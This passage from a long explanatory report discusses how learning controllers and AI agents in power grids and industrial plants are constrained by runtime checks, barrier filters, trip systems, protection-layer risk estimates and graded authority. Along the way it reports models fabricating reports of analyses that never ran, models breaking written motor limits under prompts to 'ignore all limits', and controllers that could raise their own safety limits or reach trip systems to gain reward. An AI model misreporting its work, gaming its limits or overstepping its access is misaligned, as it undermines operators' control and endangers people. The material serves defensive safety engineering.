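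They also propose a backstop that detects dangerous rhythms, slows the computers down, and disconnects some of them if that fails. The last step needs care because abruptly disconnecting a large site would cause the kind of load loss seen in Virginia.

### From a job queue to a turbine

A *job scheduler* decides which computing tasks run, when and on which machines. These decisions affect power use, which changes when a job starts, finishes, pauses or resumes, as Google Cloud has observed in its own data centres. The scheduler has no connection to a generator, and its designers may reasonably think that it only handles information.

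Suppose a scheduler learns a policy that completes as much work as possible. It manages 100,000 chips, each of which draws 1 kW more when busy than when idle. One afternoon it pauses a large training job to make room for another:

1. The chips fall idle, and 100 MW of demand disappears.
2. Generators across the grid speed up slightly, and their automatic controls reduce the flow of steam or water to the turbines.
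3. The second job starts a minute later, and the 100 MW returns.
4. The generators slow down, and their controls increase the flow again.

The scheduler can affect the turbines indirectly in this way. A large grid can absorb one such change in load, but a small one may have trouble absorbing it. If the scheduler learns that frequent switching is efficient, it will repeat the change all day. It also sets how many chips work in sync, which determines how much power demand swings during training. If its reward counts only completed work, it has no incentive to avoid either effect.

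Several schedulers can raise demand at the same time, like the water heaters. If four companies' schedulers each learn to start a 100 MW job when electricity becomes cheap, together they add the same 400 MW as the 100,000 water heaters. A safety measure could cause a sudden drop in demand instead. An emergency command that halted every job at a large site might be an excellent way to stop a dangerous model, but it would also remove the site's load within seconds unless the hardware reduced its power gradually.

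### New rules for large computing sites

American regulators have begun to treat computing as a load that needs its own rules. On 16 July, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards by 31 December (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The second big disconnection in Virginia came six days after the order.

The drafts that NERC (2026) published for comment cover how sites connect to the grid, what data they share, and how they coordinate their protection with the grid's. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the drafts would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals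 to federal regulators in November.

The first phase does not set how large a disturbance a data centre must *ride through*, or tolerate without disconnecting, which is the requirement most relevant to the Virginia events. Wharton expects NERC to add this in 2027. PJM (2026) has been working on its own requirements, including how quickly a site must return to normal power use after a fault. Its September draft would give sites already built or under way until at least November 2027 to comply. The chair of PJM's operating committee thinks the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Their owners have some reason for caution, though, because a site that stays connected through a bad disturbance risks its own equipment for the benefit of the grid.

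The first phase also calls for data on how each site responds to disturbances, so that planners can simulate many sites at once. These simulations could reveal interactions that single-site tests would miss, provided the data stay current as the sites' policies change.

The 50 MW threshold in the proposed standards leaves another gap. Ten 40 MW data centres with identical backup settings could all disconnect at the same dip, removing as much load as the water heaters add. The standards would not cover any of these data centres or heaters because each is too small.

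## Limits that hold whatever policy is generated

A rule that a data centre must ride through a voltage dip applies to the site's grid connection, so it holds whether an engineer wrote the site's control policy or a learning program recently changed it. Plant owners can set similar limits on their own controllers. Some apply to a policy before the controller adopts it, some to each command, and some to the process itself. Limits closer to the process depend less on anyone understanding the policy, but may interrupt production more abruptly.

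### Checking a rule against the plant

A consistency check at the pump station could catch the vibration rule, because that rule contradicts the one that runs both pumps. But the check only compares rules with each other, so it would pass a rule that floods the road without contradicting another rule. Engineers need a model of the water to catch a rule like that.

Suppose the road floods when the water in the pit reaches 2.5 metres. In the worst storm the engineers plan for, the water falls by 1 centimetre a minute with both pumps running and rises by 2 centimetres a minute with only one. A program can calculate how the depth changes under a proposed rule, starting from every combination of depth and vibration, and reject the rule if the depth ever reaches 2.5 metres. The original vibration rule fails because it can keep pump 2 off at any depth, which lets the water rise from 1.5 metres to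 the road in 50 minutes. The corrected rule stops pump 2 only below 1.5 metres. If the pump takes three minutes to restart, the water peaks at about 1.56 metres, and the rule passes.

The result depends on the storm and the pumps in the model. If a heavier storm arrives, or wear has cut the pumps' output, the road may still flood under a rule that passed.

This method works at the station because there are only two measurements and an engineer can write the rules down. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that complete verification of realistic learned control systems is not yet feasible, so it recommends also enforcing limits while the system runs.

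Engineers can also restrict which commands a controller can send. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that looks after the electric power systems of a fleet of service vehicles. The agent can read data and run simulations, but it can send vehicles only reversible commands with capped settings. When a vehicle overheats, the agent proposes a plan, and ordinary software checks the plan's format, values and preconditions. A simulator then predicts the risk, and if the risk is too high, a supervising program reduces the vehicle's power. If any check fails, the system sends no command and alerts a person.

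That last default is fine for a false alarm. But if the battery is overheating and the check failed because of a missing reading, the battery keeps getting hotter until the person responds. Reducing the power anyway might be a safer default, since that is easy to reverse.

### Judging a proposed action

A language model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong response. It may recognise that a reactor is losing its cooling, then rely on a suspect flow meter, exceed its authority or propose a remedy that takes effect too late. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, therefore propose to judge the action separately from the diagnosis. Their software converts a model's advice into a structured record and tests the record against a profile of the plant. The record has to pass five gates:

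| Gate | What it tests | Invented example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| T0: record | Whether the record is complete and valid | The advice names a valve that doesn't exist |
| T1: evidence | Whether the data is available, current and consistent | The advice relies on an hour-old temperature |
| T2: hazard | Whether the advice addresses the relevant danger or passes the decision up | The advice treats lost cooling as a matter of efficiency |
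| T3: permission | Authority, procedure, preconditions and reversibility | Only a supervisor may open the valve |
| T4: consequences | The predicted physical effects over a set period | The reactor cools at first, then overheats |

An action that fails any gate gets no score. Without this rule, an action that was physically disastrous but perfect in every other respect would still score 70%, because the scoring formula gives physical consequences 30% of the weight.

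The profile also fixes how far ahead the consequence check simulates, so a model can't pass by proposing something that goes wrong just after the simulation ends.

The same advice may pass at one level of authority and fail at another. At the lowest level, the model can only explain, recommend checks and suggest escalation. At the next, it can propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and at the highest it can propose actions within a predefined range. The model can't gain authority by stating that the situation requires it. Waiting, checking a reading and calling a supervisor are all valid actions, and one test case on a distillation column requires the model to escalate.

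The first release, from August 2026, contains profiles of a reactor and a distillation column but no results for any language model, so it does not yet show how often industrial advice would pass. Misra and colleagues also warn that an incomplete profile can produce misleading verdicts. The pump station's engineers left water depth out of their guidance and could just as easily leave it out of a profile.

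### Checks outside the language model

Checks can also run between a language model and a motor. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *APEXA* (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory, which operates a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays for experiments. Their agent mainly analyses data, but it can also move the motors that position equipment. Before any motor command goes out, ordinary code checks the target position, the limit switches, the size of the move, the speed, and the duration of any continuous movement.

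The researchers wrote 50 scenarios that should end in refusal, such as an instruction to ignore all limits and move to position 999. They ran these on four language models with a simulated motor controller. The code let no unsafe command through in the 200 trials. When the rules appeared only in the models' instructions, 15 of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. Nine of those commands were single moves across more than half of a motor's range, and four were moves to positions outside it.

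The zero is expected, because the code blocks the violations that the scenarios call for. The 15 failures are more informative because they show that capable models, given the rules in writing, still broke them in 7.5% of trials. The comparison dates from May 2026 and was run only once, so newer models might follow written rules more reliably, but the code blocks these violations whether or not they do.

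Each of the five checks, as Tripathi and colleagues describe them, concerns the movement of a single motor. Two motors might each stay within their own range and still push two pieces of equipment into each other, as in the house with the fan, the vents and the heater, where each rule was safe by itself but the combination was not.

Tripathi and colleagues also found that models sometimes wrote full reports, including file sizes, on analyses that had never run. Their system now refuses to report a result unless the tool that should have produced it ran. A similar safeguard in a plant could catch an agent that reported a test of the trip system that never took place. It wouldn't catch a test that ran but proved nothing, for example because someone had disconnected the sensor beforehand.

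### Why retries weaken some checks

A check that compares a number with a limit gives the same answer however often a controller repeats a command. Other checks rely on a statistical prediction, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose such a check wrongly approves 5% of the dangerous commands it sees. That might be acceptable for one command. But language-model agents usually try something else after a rejection, and every new attempt is another chance for the check to make a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of k dangerous commands gets through is

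1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

If a check independently misses 5% of unsafe commands, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty, as Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. This is true even if the agent isn't trying to defeat the check. Retrying adds no risk if the check makes the same mistake on every command, but it isn't safe to assume that it does.

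Wan and colleagues solve this by calculating the whole set of safe commands from the state of the plant before looking at any proposal. For the filling tank, the check might calculate that any inflow up to 0.3 m³ per minute is safe. It would then reject 0.5 m³ per minute every time a controller proposed it.

Two further conditions apply. The controller must have no other way to reach the actuator, and a fallback that engineers have shown to be safe must take over when the check rejects a command. If calculating the safe set involves no randomness, then

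probability of harm ≤ Γ + η

where Γ is the probability that the plant's true state is ever outside the range that the check allows for, and η is the probability that the engineers' safety case for the commands and the fallback fails. Neither term depends on the controller. The bound holds even if someone replaces the controller halfway through with one designed to cause harm, so it covers the malignant devices that Calo and colleagues worried about as well as honest mistakes.

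If a policy changes every two weeks, no version runs long enough to build up a useful record, so testing alone isn't enough. But the check, the sensors and the fallback stay the same, so engineers can gather evidence about them for years.

A small exception can remove the guarantee. Designers may want to save time by skipping the check whenever the controller reports high confidence. If a controller always reports high confidence, rightly or wrongly, the check would never run.

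### A simple controller in reserve

A fallback can itself be a controller. In the *Simplex* design, from the late 1990s, a complex, unverified controller runs the process while a simple, verified one stands by. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the simple controller takes over when the system approaches an unsafe region.

For the tank, the complex controller might be a learned policy that fills it when electricity is cheap. The simple one only closes the inlet valve. The monitoring program has to switch to the simple controller by 9.75 m³, while closing the valve can still prevent a spill. If the program reads the level only once a minute, another 0.5 m³ can enter between readings, so it has to switch at 9.25 m³.

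This calculation assumes that the inflow never exceeds 0.5 m³ per minute. If someone later fits a pump that delivers twice as much, switching at 9.25 m³ would be too late and the program would have to switch at 8.5 m³, but nothing in the learned policy would show this.

Other processes need a more capable backup controller, one that can keep a reactor cool or an aircraft flying from any state in which the complex controller might leave it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the complex controller can therefore operate only where engineers have proved that the backup works. If the proof covers only a small region, the monitor will often interrupt a policy that was operating safely. The paper presents a less conservative way to calculate that region for mobile robots. In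 tests, the robot stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults and when it ran a policy trained by imitation.

### A filter for the filling tank

Simplex either leaves the complex controller alone or replaces it. A *barrier filter*, the last module before the plant, instead adjusts individual commands. It changes a command only if the command would break a safety condition, and then makes the smallest change that avoids this.

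Let x be the amount of liquid in the tank, M the most that the owners want in it, and q the net inflow, meaning inflow minus outflow. The filter enforces

q ≤ a(M − x)

where a is a rate that engineers choose. The room left in the tank is h = M − x, and it shrinks at the rate q. The condition therefore prevents the room from shrinking by more than a fixed fraction of itself per minute:

dh/dt = −q ≥ −ah, and so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at)

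The expression on the right keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the tank can approach M but never pass it. The derivation doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds for any sequence of requests, whether they come from an engineer, a neural network or an intruder.

Take M = 9 m³ and a = 0.1 per minute, with a controller that keeps requesting a net inflow of 0.5 m³ per minute:

| Liquid in the tank | Most the filter permits | What the controller gets |
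|---|---|---|
| 3 m³ | 0.6 m³ per minute | 0.5 |
| 4 m³ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 m³ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 8 m³ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 m³ | 0 | 0 |

The price is time. Without the filter, the tank goes from 6 to 8 m³ in four minutes. With the filter it takes eleven.

*When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with a larger value of a as less restrictive but more short-sighted. With a = 0.5, the filter doesn't interfere until the tank holds 8 m³, which removes the delay between 6 and 8. With a = 5, it doesn't interfere until 8.9 m³, and then the valve can't close fast enough. Another 0.25 m³ may enter in the 30 seconds the valve needs to close, which would bring the tank to 9.15 m³. This overshoot doesn't cause a spill, because the engineers set M at 9 m³ in a tank that holds 10.

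### False readings

All these calculations use a measured level. If the gauge sticks at 6 m³, the filter allows 0.3 m³ per minute indefinitely, and the tank overflows after about 13 minutes instead of 8. A Simplex monitor or trip system that uses the same gauge never acts.

Much the same happened at the Buncefield oil depot. Tank 912 was filling at 550 m³ an hour when its gauge stopped moving at about 3 a.m., according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). The tank should have been full by 5:20, so there were more than two hours to stop the flow. But the alarms took their readings from the stuck gauge, according to an analysis published by the JRC, the European Commission's research service. The gauge had stuck so often before that staff had started using alarm clocks to time the filling.

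The depot's high-level switch was independent of the gauge and should have been enough, but it failed too, because it was in the wrong position. The company that installed and maintained it hadn't understood why its modes of operation mattered. Testing is the only way to find out whether an independent safeguard works.

Better software can't make up for missing information. Suppose a tank's readings look much the same whether it holds 6 m³ or is nearly full. Wan and colleagues prove that any check must then satisfy

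α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the probability that the check permits an inflow when the tank is nearly full and the inflow is dangerous, and β is the probability that it refuses the same inflow when there is plenty of room. δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With a stuck gauge and no other instrument, δ is 0. A check that permits the inflow at most 1% of the time when the tank is nearly full must then refuse it at least 99% of the time when there is plenty of room.

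The owners can escape this by adding information. A flow meter on the inlet would show liquid entering while the gauge stands still, and if the outlet is shut, the two readings can't both be right. A separate JRC document reports that Buncefield's gauge system could compare the movement operators expected with the movement it measured, but that nobody appears to have set this function up correctly for tank 912. The owners can also choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as stopping the flow until somebody has looked into the tank.

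A second copy of the same equipment guards against random breakdowns but not against a design fault, because both copies have it. According to *GURU* (2026), software faults shared by every identical copy are the main concern of this kind in the digital controls of nuclear plants, and the established defence is to use different designs. The same may be true of language models, since the safety adviser in the simulated nuclear control room ran on the same model as the operators and had mixed results.

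### Wrong models and weak actuators

Even with a perfect gauge, a filter can fail because its model of the plant is wrong. The tank's inlet valve controls only the inflow, so the filter has to estimate the outflow. Suppose it estimates 0.2 m³ per minute, but the outlet is blocked. When the tank reaches 9 m³, the filter still permits an inflow of 0.2 m³ per minute, matching the estimated outflow. It cuts the inflow further as the level rises, but not by enough, and the tank overflows about seven minutes after passing the limit.

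Engineers could prevent this by having the filter assume that nothing leaves the tank. The tank would then fill more slowly whenever the outlet was working, even though a blockage may never happen.

Sometimes the reading and the model are both right but the equipment isn't strong enough. Suppose the reactor's cooling can remove at most 5 megawatts of heat. The reaction gives off 4 megawatts at 80 °C and, because heat speeds it up, 5 megawatts at 95 °C. Above 95 °C, the vessel keeps getting hotter even with the cooling valve fully open. If a filter controls only this valve and lets the temperature reach 100 °C, it can no longer stop the rise. The filter's temperature limit therefore has to be well below 95 °C, although the steel could withstand much higher temperatures.

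Choi and colleagues' analysis assumes actuators of unlimited strength, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic. On an aircraft, a filter may call for a correction that the control surfaces cannot make because they are already close to their limits of angle or speed. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) argues that the software must be able to distinguish this situation from a failed calculation. After a failed calculation, a second method might still find a safe command. If no safe command exists, further calculation wastes time, and other equipment has to act.

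It is better to find out before the flight whether the actuators can deliver the control that the safety filter might need. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) derives a way to check this for one class of systems. The method calculates the filter's largest possible requirement, allowing for outside disturbances and errors in the model, and compares it with the actuators' limits.

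### Harm that no limit mentions

A filter protects only the quantities in its conditions, and it can make others worse. Choi and colleagues simulated a cart with a pole hinged on top. The controller was supposed to hold the pole at 55 degrees from upright, with a limit of 60, but it overshot the limit. They added a filter that prevented this by pushing the cart. The pole then stayed within 60 degrees, but the cart drifted steadily away because every push added momentum and the filter had no condition on the cart's position. In a real laboratory, the cart would presumably have hit a wall. Adding a condition on the cart's position and speed solved the problem.

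The tank's filter could similarly protect one tank by filling another. Suppose the liquid comes from a second tank upstream, which receives 0.5 m³ per minute. When the filter cuts the flow between them to 0.1 m³ per minute, the upstream tank gains 0.4 m³ per minute.

Limits on individual devices also fail to prevent harm that many devices cause together. Even if each of the island's 100,000 water heaters had a flawless filter for temperature and pressure, together they could still add 400 MW to the grid at once. Preventing that requires a limit on their combined demand, which no single heater can measure.

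It isn't practical to keep adding conditions until they cover everything, because somebody has to think of each one and conditions can conflict. If both tanks are nearly full, one filter would reduce the flow between them and the other would increase it. The solution is to stop liquid from entering the upstream tank, but neither filter controls the inlet valve.

### Trips, relief valves and mechanical stops

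Filters can fail in many ways, so owners of dangerous plants also need protection that is independent of the filter's software, and preferably of its sensors and valves. This protection is cruder, but it works whatever the policy is, and some of it uses no software.

| Protection | Example | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip system | A float switch at 9.5 m³ closes a second inlet valve | The switch works and the valve closes in time | Someone leaves the switch disabled, or the valve jams |
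| Relief valve | A spring keeps the valve shut until the reactor's pressure forces it open | Gas can escape faster than the reaction produces it | Dirt or corrosion holds the valve shut, or the reaction is too fast |
| Mechanical stop | A metal block prevents the inlet valve from opening far enough to pass more than 0.2 m³ per minute | The supply pressure stays the same | Someone installs a stronger pump |
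| Overflow pipe | The pipe carries excess liquid to a spare tank | The spare tank has room | The pipe clogs, or the spare tank is already full |

The limits have to be chosen together. The filter should keep the tank below 9 m³, so the trip at 9.5 m³ acts only if the filter has failed. The trip has its own valve because a jammed inlet valve could be why the filter failed. Up to 0.25 m³ enters while this second valve closes, so the tank holds at most 9.75 m³.

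The mechanical stop is the simplest device in the table and may help the people in the control room the most. With the stop, a tank containing 6 m³ takes 20 minutes to overflow instead of 8, which is enough for the operator, who needs 11.5 minutes. A learned policy cannot shorten this time by opening the valve further, but it could by keeping the tank fuller. The stop also slows every ordinary filling, so going from empty to 9 m³ takes 45 minutes instead of 18.

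Relief valves limit an accident without entirely preventing it. The reactor's valve protects the vessel by releasing some of its contents, and if those contents are poisonous, they have to go somewhere that can contain or destroy them. Engineers must also size the opening for the fastest reaction they think possible. A self-generated policy that finds a more productive mixture of chemicals could cause a faster reaction, and the valve might then be too small even if it works perfectly.

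After Buncefield, investigators recommended that a high-integrity system prevent tanks from overfilling. They also wanted the industry to agree on methods for working out how reliable such a system needs to be, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*.

### Limits that the controller can change

The filter's limit of 9 m³ is a number stored in a computer. If a learning controller can change that number and its reward depends on how much the tank holds, it may well learn to raise the limit to 9.9 m³. It can learn this without any concept of safety, because the limit is just another setting that affects its reward.

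The owners can keep the limit on a separate device that accepts changes only when someone turns a physical key, but they also have to consider who can reach that device indirectly. In the Triton case, the intruders reached the safety controllers through a computer that engineers used to program them. An AI agent with maintenance access to such a computer would have the same route, even if nobody meant to give it authority over the trip system. CISA and its partners also warn that an outsider may be able to manipulate an AI system into bypassing safety measures, so this access is a risk even if the agent has a good record.

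No controller can edit a spring or a metal block, but springs rust, and an agent can affect whether anyone notices the rust. If the council's record-keeping agent had deleted the entry for a relief valve instead of a pump, the valve would have missed its inspections while people still relied on it.

### What the protection costs

Limits reduce production even when they work perfectly, as the slower filling of the tank shows. They can also make a process less steady. Jäger and colleagues note that filters may cause *chattering*, in which commands flip rapidly back and forth, and that this can wear out a valve. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) found that, in an aircraft simulation, a common type of filter kept the rate at which the nose rose or fell within its limit. But while the filter was active, it also made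 the aircraft harder to control and brought the control system to the edge of stability, where a small error in the model could matter a great deal.

A trip system can also act when nothing is wrong. Suppose each float switch gives a false signal once in ten years. Two switches, either of which can stop the plant, will cause twice as many false trips. With three switches and a rule that two must agree, a single false signal no longer stops the plant, and a single dead switch no longer prevents a trip. The three-switch system costs more and still fails if dirt jams two switches at once.

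A false trip can be dangerous, as when it stops the underpass pumps in a storm and the road floods. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Staff may also disable a safeguard that keeps stopping the plant for no reason. A slightly less sensitive trip that stays switched on could therefore protect people better than a very sensitive one.

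A self-generated policy adds a problem that is easier to overlook. A controller that gets more reward for a fuller tank will tend to hold the level just below the limit enforced by the filter. The tank then spends most of its time near 9 m³ instead of reaching that level only occasionally. A gauge error that would have been harmless at 5 m³ can now cause a spill, and the trip at 9.5 m³ has to act more often than its designers planned.

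Owners can watch for this by counting how often the filter changes a command. If it changed 1 command in 1,000 last month and 1 in 10 this month, the policy has probably moved closer to the limit, even if the tank has never held more than 9 m³.

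## Estimating the risk and deciding how much authority to grant

The more often a controller reaches its limits, the more safety depends on the protection behind them. Before owners decide what a controller may do, they need to know which of its commands could be dangerous, how often it will give them, and how likely the protection is to fail. Engineers use one method to find the dangerous commands and another to estimate how often those commands would cause an accident.

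### Finding the unsafe commands

*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of broken parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that a loss can follow even when every component in a control loop works properly. At the pump station, the road flooded even though the vibration sensor, the template and the pump all did what their designers intended.

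Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, divide the method into five steps. At the pump station, engineers would:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a drowning, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as 2.5 metres of water in the pit. Heavy rain isn't a hazard in this sense, because the engineers can't prevent it.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back.
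3. Ask, for each command, when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why the controller might give the command at such a time.
5. Write requirements that prevent it.

For the command "stop pump 2", the third step might produce this list:

| How the command can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong context | The pump stops in a storm with the pit nearly full |
| Missing | The pump keeps running after a technician's sleeve catches in it |
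| Wrong timing | The pump stops for a routine swap before pump 1 has started |
| Wrong amount | The pump slows by half when a tenth would have ended the vibration |

Because of the sleeve, the engineers can't use the simplest requirement, that the controller never stop a pump in a storm. They might instead forbid it to stop pump 2 when the water is above 1.5 metres, and give technicians a switch that always works.

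*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts people, teams, programs and language-model agents as controllers in the diagram. This makes the method useful for self-generated policies, because engineers can treat the rule generator as a controller whose command is "adopt this rule" and ask when that command is unsafe. It might be unsafe, for example, when a new sensor differs from any that the template's writers had in mind. If someone had asked this before the contractor arrived, the station could have waited for an engineer's approval.

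A neural network is harder to analyse because it has no separate rules to examine, so Senczyszyn and colleagues rely on experiments. They trained a simulated delivery drone to fly through a forest and divided its flight into navigation, avoiding obstacles and landing. Their method tests each phase under worsening conditions, such as winds of up to 40 miles per hour, noisy sensors and delayed motors. Engineers use the failures to restrict where the drone may fly or to change its training. After retraining, they repeat the analysis because the new policy may fail in new ways.

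The researchers say this can't provide a formal guarantee, and people still have to interpret the results. That is workable for a drone that retrains a few times before delivery, but for a controller that retrains every night, engineers would have to automate the interpretation too.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

STPA doesn't estimate how often an accident will happen. *Layer-of-protection analysis* (LOPA) does. A *protection layer* is a safeguard that can stop an accident sequence even if the controller and the other safeguards fail. The calculation is

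accident frequency = λ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where λ is the number of *hazardous demands* a year, meaning situations that would end in an accident if no layer stepped in, and each p is the probability that a layer fails when needed. For an operator's response to an alarm, *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) lists 0.1, the same typical value as HSE.

Suppose the reactor's controller makes a hazardous demand once every ten years, and the plant has three layers:

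| Step | Value | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| The controller makes a hazardous demand | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| The operator fails to respond to the alarm | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| The trip system fails | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| The relief valve fails | 0.01 | Once in 1,000,000 years |

Owners compare the estimated accident rate with a target. If the rate is too high, they add another layer of protection or improve an existing one, as *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) describes. If this plant's owners accept one accident in 100,000 years, the reactor passes, because its estimated rate is a tenth of that.

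Now suppose the owners install a controller that writes its own policy. They let it adjust the alarms, because operators complain about false ones, and the trip limit, because needless shutdowns are expensive. The controller can now silence the alarm and raise the limit, so one bad policy could overheat the reactor and disable two of its safeguards. The owners should therefore leave both safeguards out of the estimate. That leaves 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one accident in a thousand years. The estimated risk is a thousand times higher, although the alarm, the trip system and the valve are the same.

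Counting neither layer may seem too strict, since the controller might never touch them. Let c be the probability that whatever causes a hazardous demand also disables both the alarm and the trip. The frequency is then

0.1 × 0.01 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.001]

If c is 0, the frequency is the original one in a million years. If c is 1%, the frequency is 11 times higher and the reactor misses its target. Even at 0.1%, the frequency doubles. The owners of a new learning controller have no data that could show c is that small, so they should either remove the access or stop counting the layers as protection.

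### Why a self-generated policy upsets the calculation

Engineers estimate λ for conventional equipment from field data, but a policy that a controller wrote last week has none. By the 3/n rule, after a year without a hazardous demand, they can conclude only that λ is probably below three a year. They would need 30 such years with the same policy to support the figure of 0.1 a year.

This matters less when more layers protect the reactor. At three demands a year, the reactor would have an accident about once in 33,000 years with all three layers, which misses the target by a factor of three, and once every 33 years with only the relief valve. With good independent protection, a rough estimate of a controller's λ can therefore be enough to use it.

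*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that the multiplication also assumes the layers are independent of one another and of the initiating event. A self-generated policy can break this assumption even without access to any safeguard. If it runs the reactor hotter to increase output, hazardous demands become more frequent. The operator also has less time to respond, so the 0.1 is too optimistic, and the relief valve may be too small for the faster reaction. An engineer who updated only λ would miss the changes to the other numbers in the formula.

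Communication links cause a similar problem. Tantawy and colleagues note that the process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, strongly recommends separating the control and safety systems completely, down to their sensors, valves and power supplies. Yet many plants connect the two systems with a data link.

Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of taking over the controller, a 1% chance of taking over the trip system directly, and a 50% chance of getting from the controller to the trip system over the link. Without the link, the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. With it, the researchers' formula gives

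0.1 × (0.01 + 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5) = 5.05%

which is about fifty times as high. The probabilities are invented, but the effect is general. An AI agent that already runs the controller wouldn't even need to break in before using the link.

*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* recommends using *fault trees* when layers depend on each other. These diagrams trace which combinations of failures lead to an accident. They can handle shared causes, but they require specialist tools and someone who knows about each dependency, including any that a new policy has added.

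### Five grades of authority

These calculations suggest grading a controller by what it can change. For the reactor, with its usual setpoint of 80 °C and its trip at 110 °C, the grades might look like this:

| Grade | Example | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends opening the cooling valve further | Operators can check the advice against other instruments, and have time to |
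| Act within fixed bounds | Moves the valve within a range that a separate device enforces | Tests of that device and of the fallback; analysis of the worst sequence of permitted moves |
| Change setpoints | Chooses a target between 75 and 85 °C | All of the above, plus proof that the alarm, trip and relief valve are adequate at every permitted combination of setpoints |
| Change control logic | Writes a new rule for the valve | All of the above, plus an automatic check of every new version against a model of the plant; protection that meets the target even if λ is high |
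| Change protection | Raises the trip limit to 115 °C | A new hazard analysis and independent human approval for each change |

Software that only gives advice needs the least evidence, provided that people evaluate the advice. If operators accept every recommendation within seconds, the software is in effect changing the setpoints, and its owners should ask for the same evidence as they would if it changed them directly. Owners can test whether operators are evaluating the advice by occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless recommendation and counting how many operators reject it.

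Authority to change setpoints should have its own grade. Moving a valve within bounds may disturb the temperature for only a few minutes, but a new setpoint can reduce the safety margin for every later fault, as keeping a tank fuller does.

A controller with authority over control logic can change the behaviour that the owners tested, so they can't rely on a low demand rate λ. If the reactor's three layers are independent, they fail together once in 100,000 demands. The target of one accident in 100,000 years therefore allows one demand a year, ten times the original estimate. If the owners think a new policy might make ten demands a year, they need another layer that fails at most once in ten demands.

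At the top grade, evidence about the controller helps little. If the controller can alter the alarm and the trip, only the relief valve is left as protection, and λ would have to be 0.0001 to match the original million years. Confirming that by observation would take about 30,000 years without a hazardous demand.

Letting the controller lower the trip limit but never raise it is a reasonable compromise for the reactor if shutting it down is safe. It would be a mistake at the pump station, where a more sensitive trip might stop the pumps in a storm.

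A controller often has permissions at several grades, and the most powerful one should determine its risk rating. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, apply this principle to AI agents of all kinds. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act and how easily someone can reverse its actions. Suppose an agent scores 3 for irreversible actions and 1 for everything else. Its average is only 14/12, or about 1.2, but under their rule a single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier.

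That rule is sound, but three tiers are too few for running a plant. An agent that sends emails nobody can unsend would be in the same tier as one that can vent a reactor. The scores also don't account for protection layers, so adding a relief valve wouldn't change the result.

Owners also have to review the grade when the controller changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) states the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the AI's actual capabilities and autonomy "at all times". After a model upgrade, an agent with the same permissions may find a route to the trip system that its predecessor couldn't. A cautious owner would return the upgraded agent to advising until it had passed the tests again.

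### What official guidance says

In guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies concluded that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They reasoned that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false data.

The sentence concerns safety decisions, so it clearly excludes a language model that sets the trip limit, but not one that schedules maintenance or summarises alarms. Setpoints are less clear, since choosing 85 °C is an economic decision for an office boiler and partly a safety decision for a reactor. The guidance's general caution about active control by AI applies there too.

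The agencies also advise owners to consider whether an established technology would work before choosing AI. The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency and one of the nine, summarises the test as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). For systems that only advise, the agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant, so that the AI has no permanent connection back in. Owners should also be able to disable AI features, and should log the AI's actions under its own identity. Without such a log, investigators might be unable to tell whether a person or an agent had changed a setpoint.

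In the guidance's worked example, an AI system predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The example lists only one risk, that staff may replace equipment too early. Missing a failure could be much worse, and an STPA table would have listed that risk under "missing".

All of this advice is voluntary. The agencies themselves say that the document imposes no requirements.

### What EU law requires, and when

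European law is binding, but many of the relevant duties don't apply yet:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
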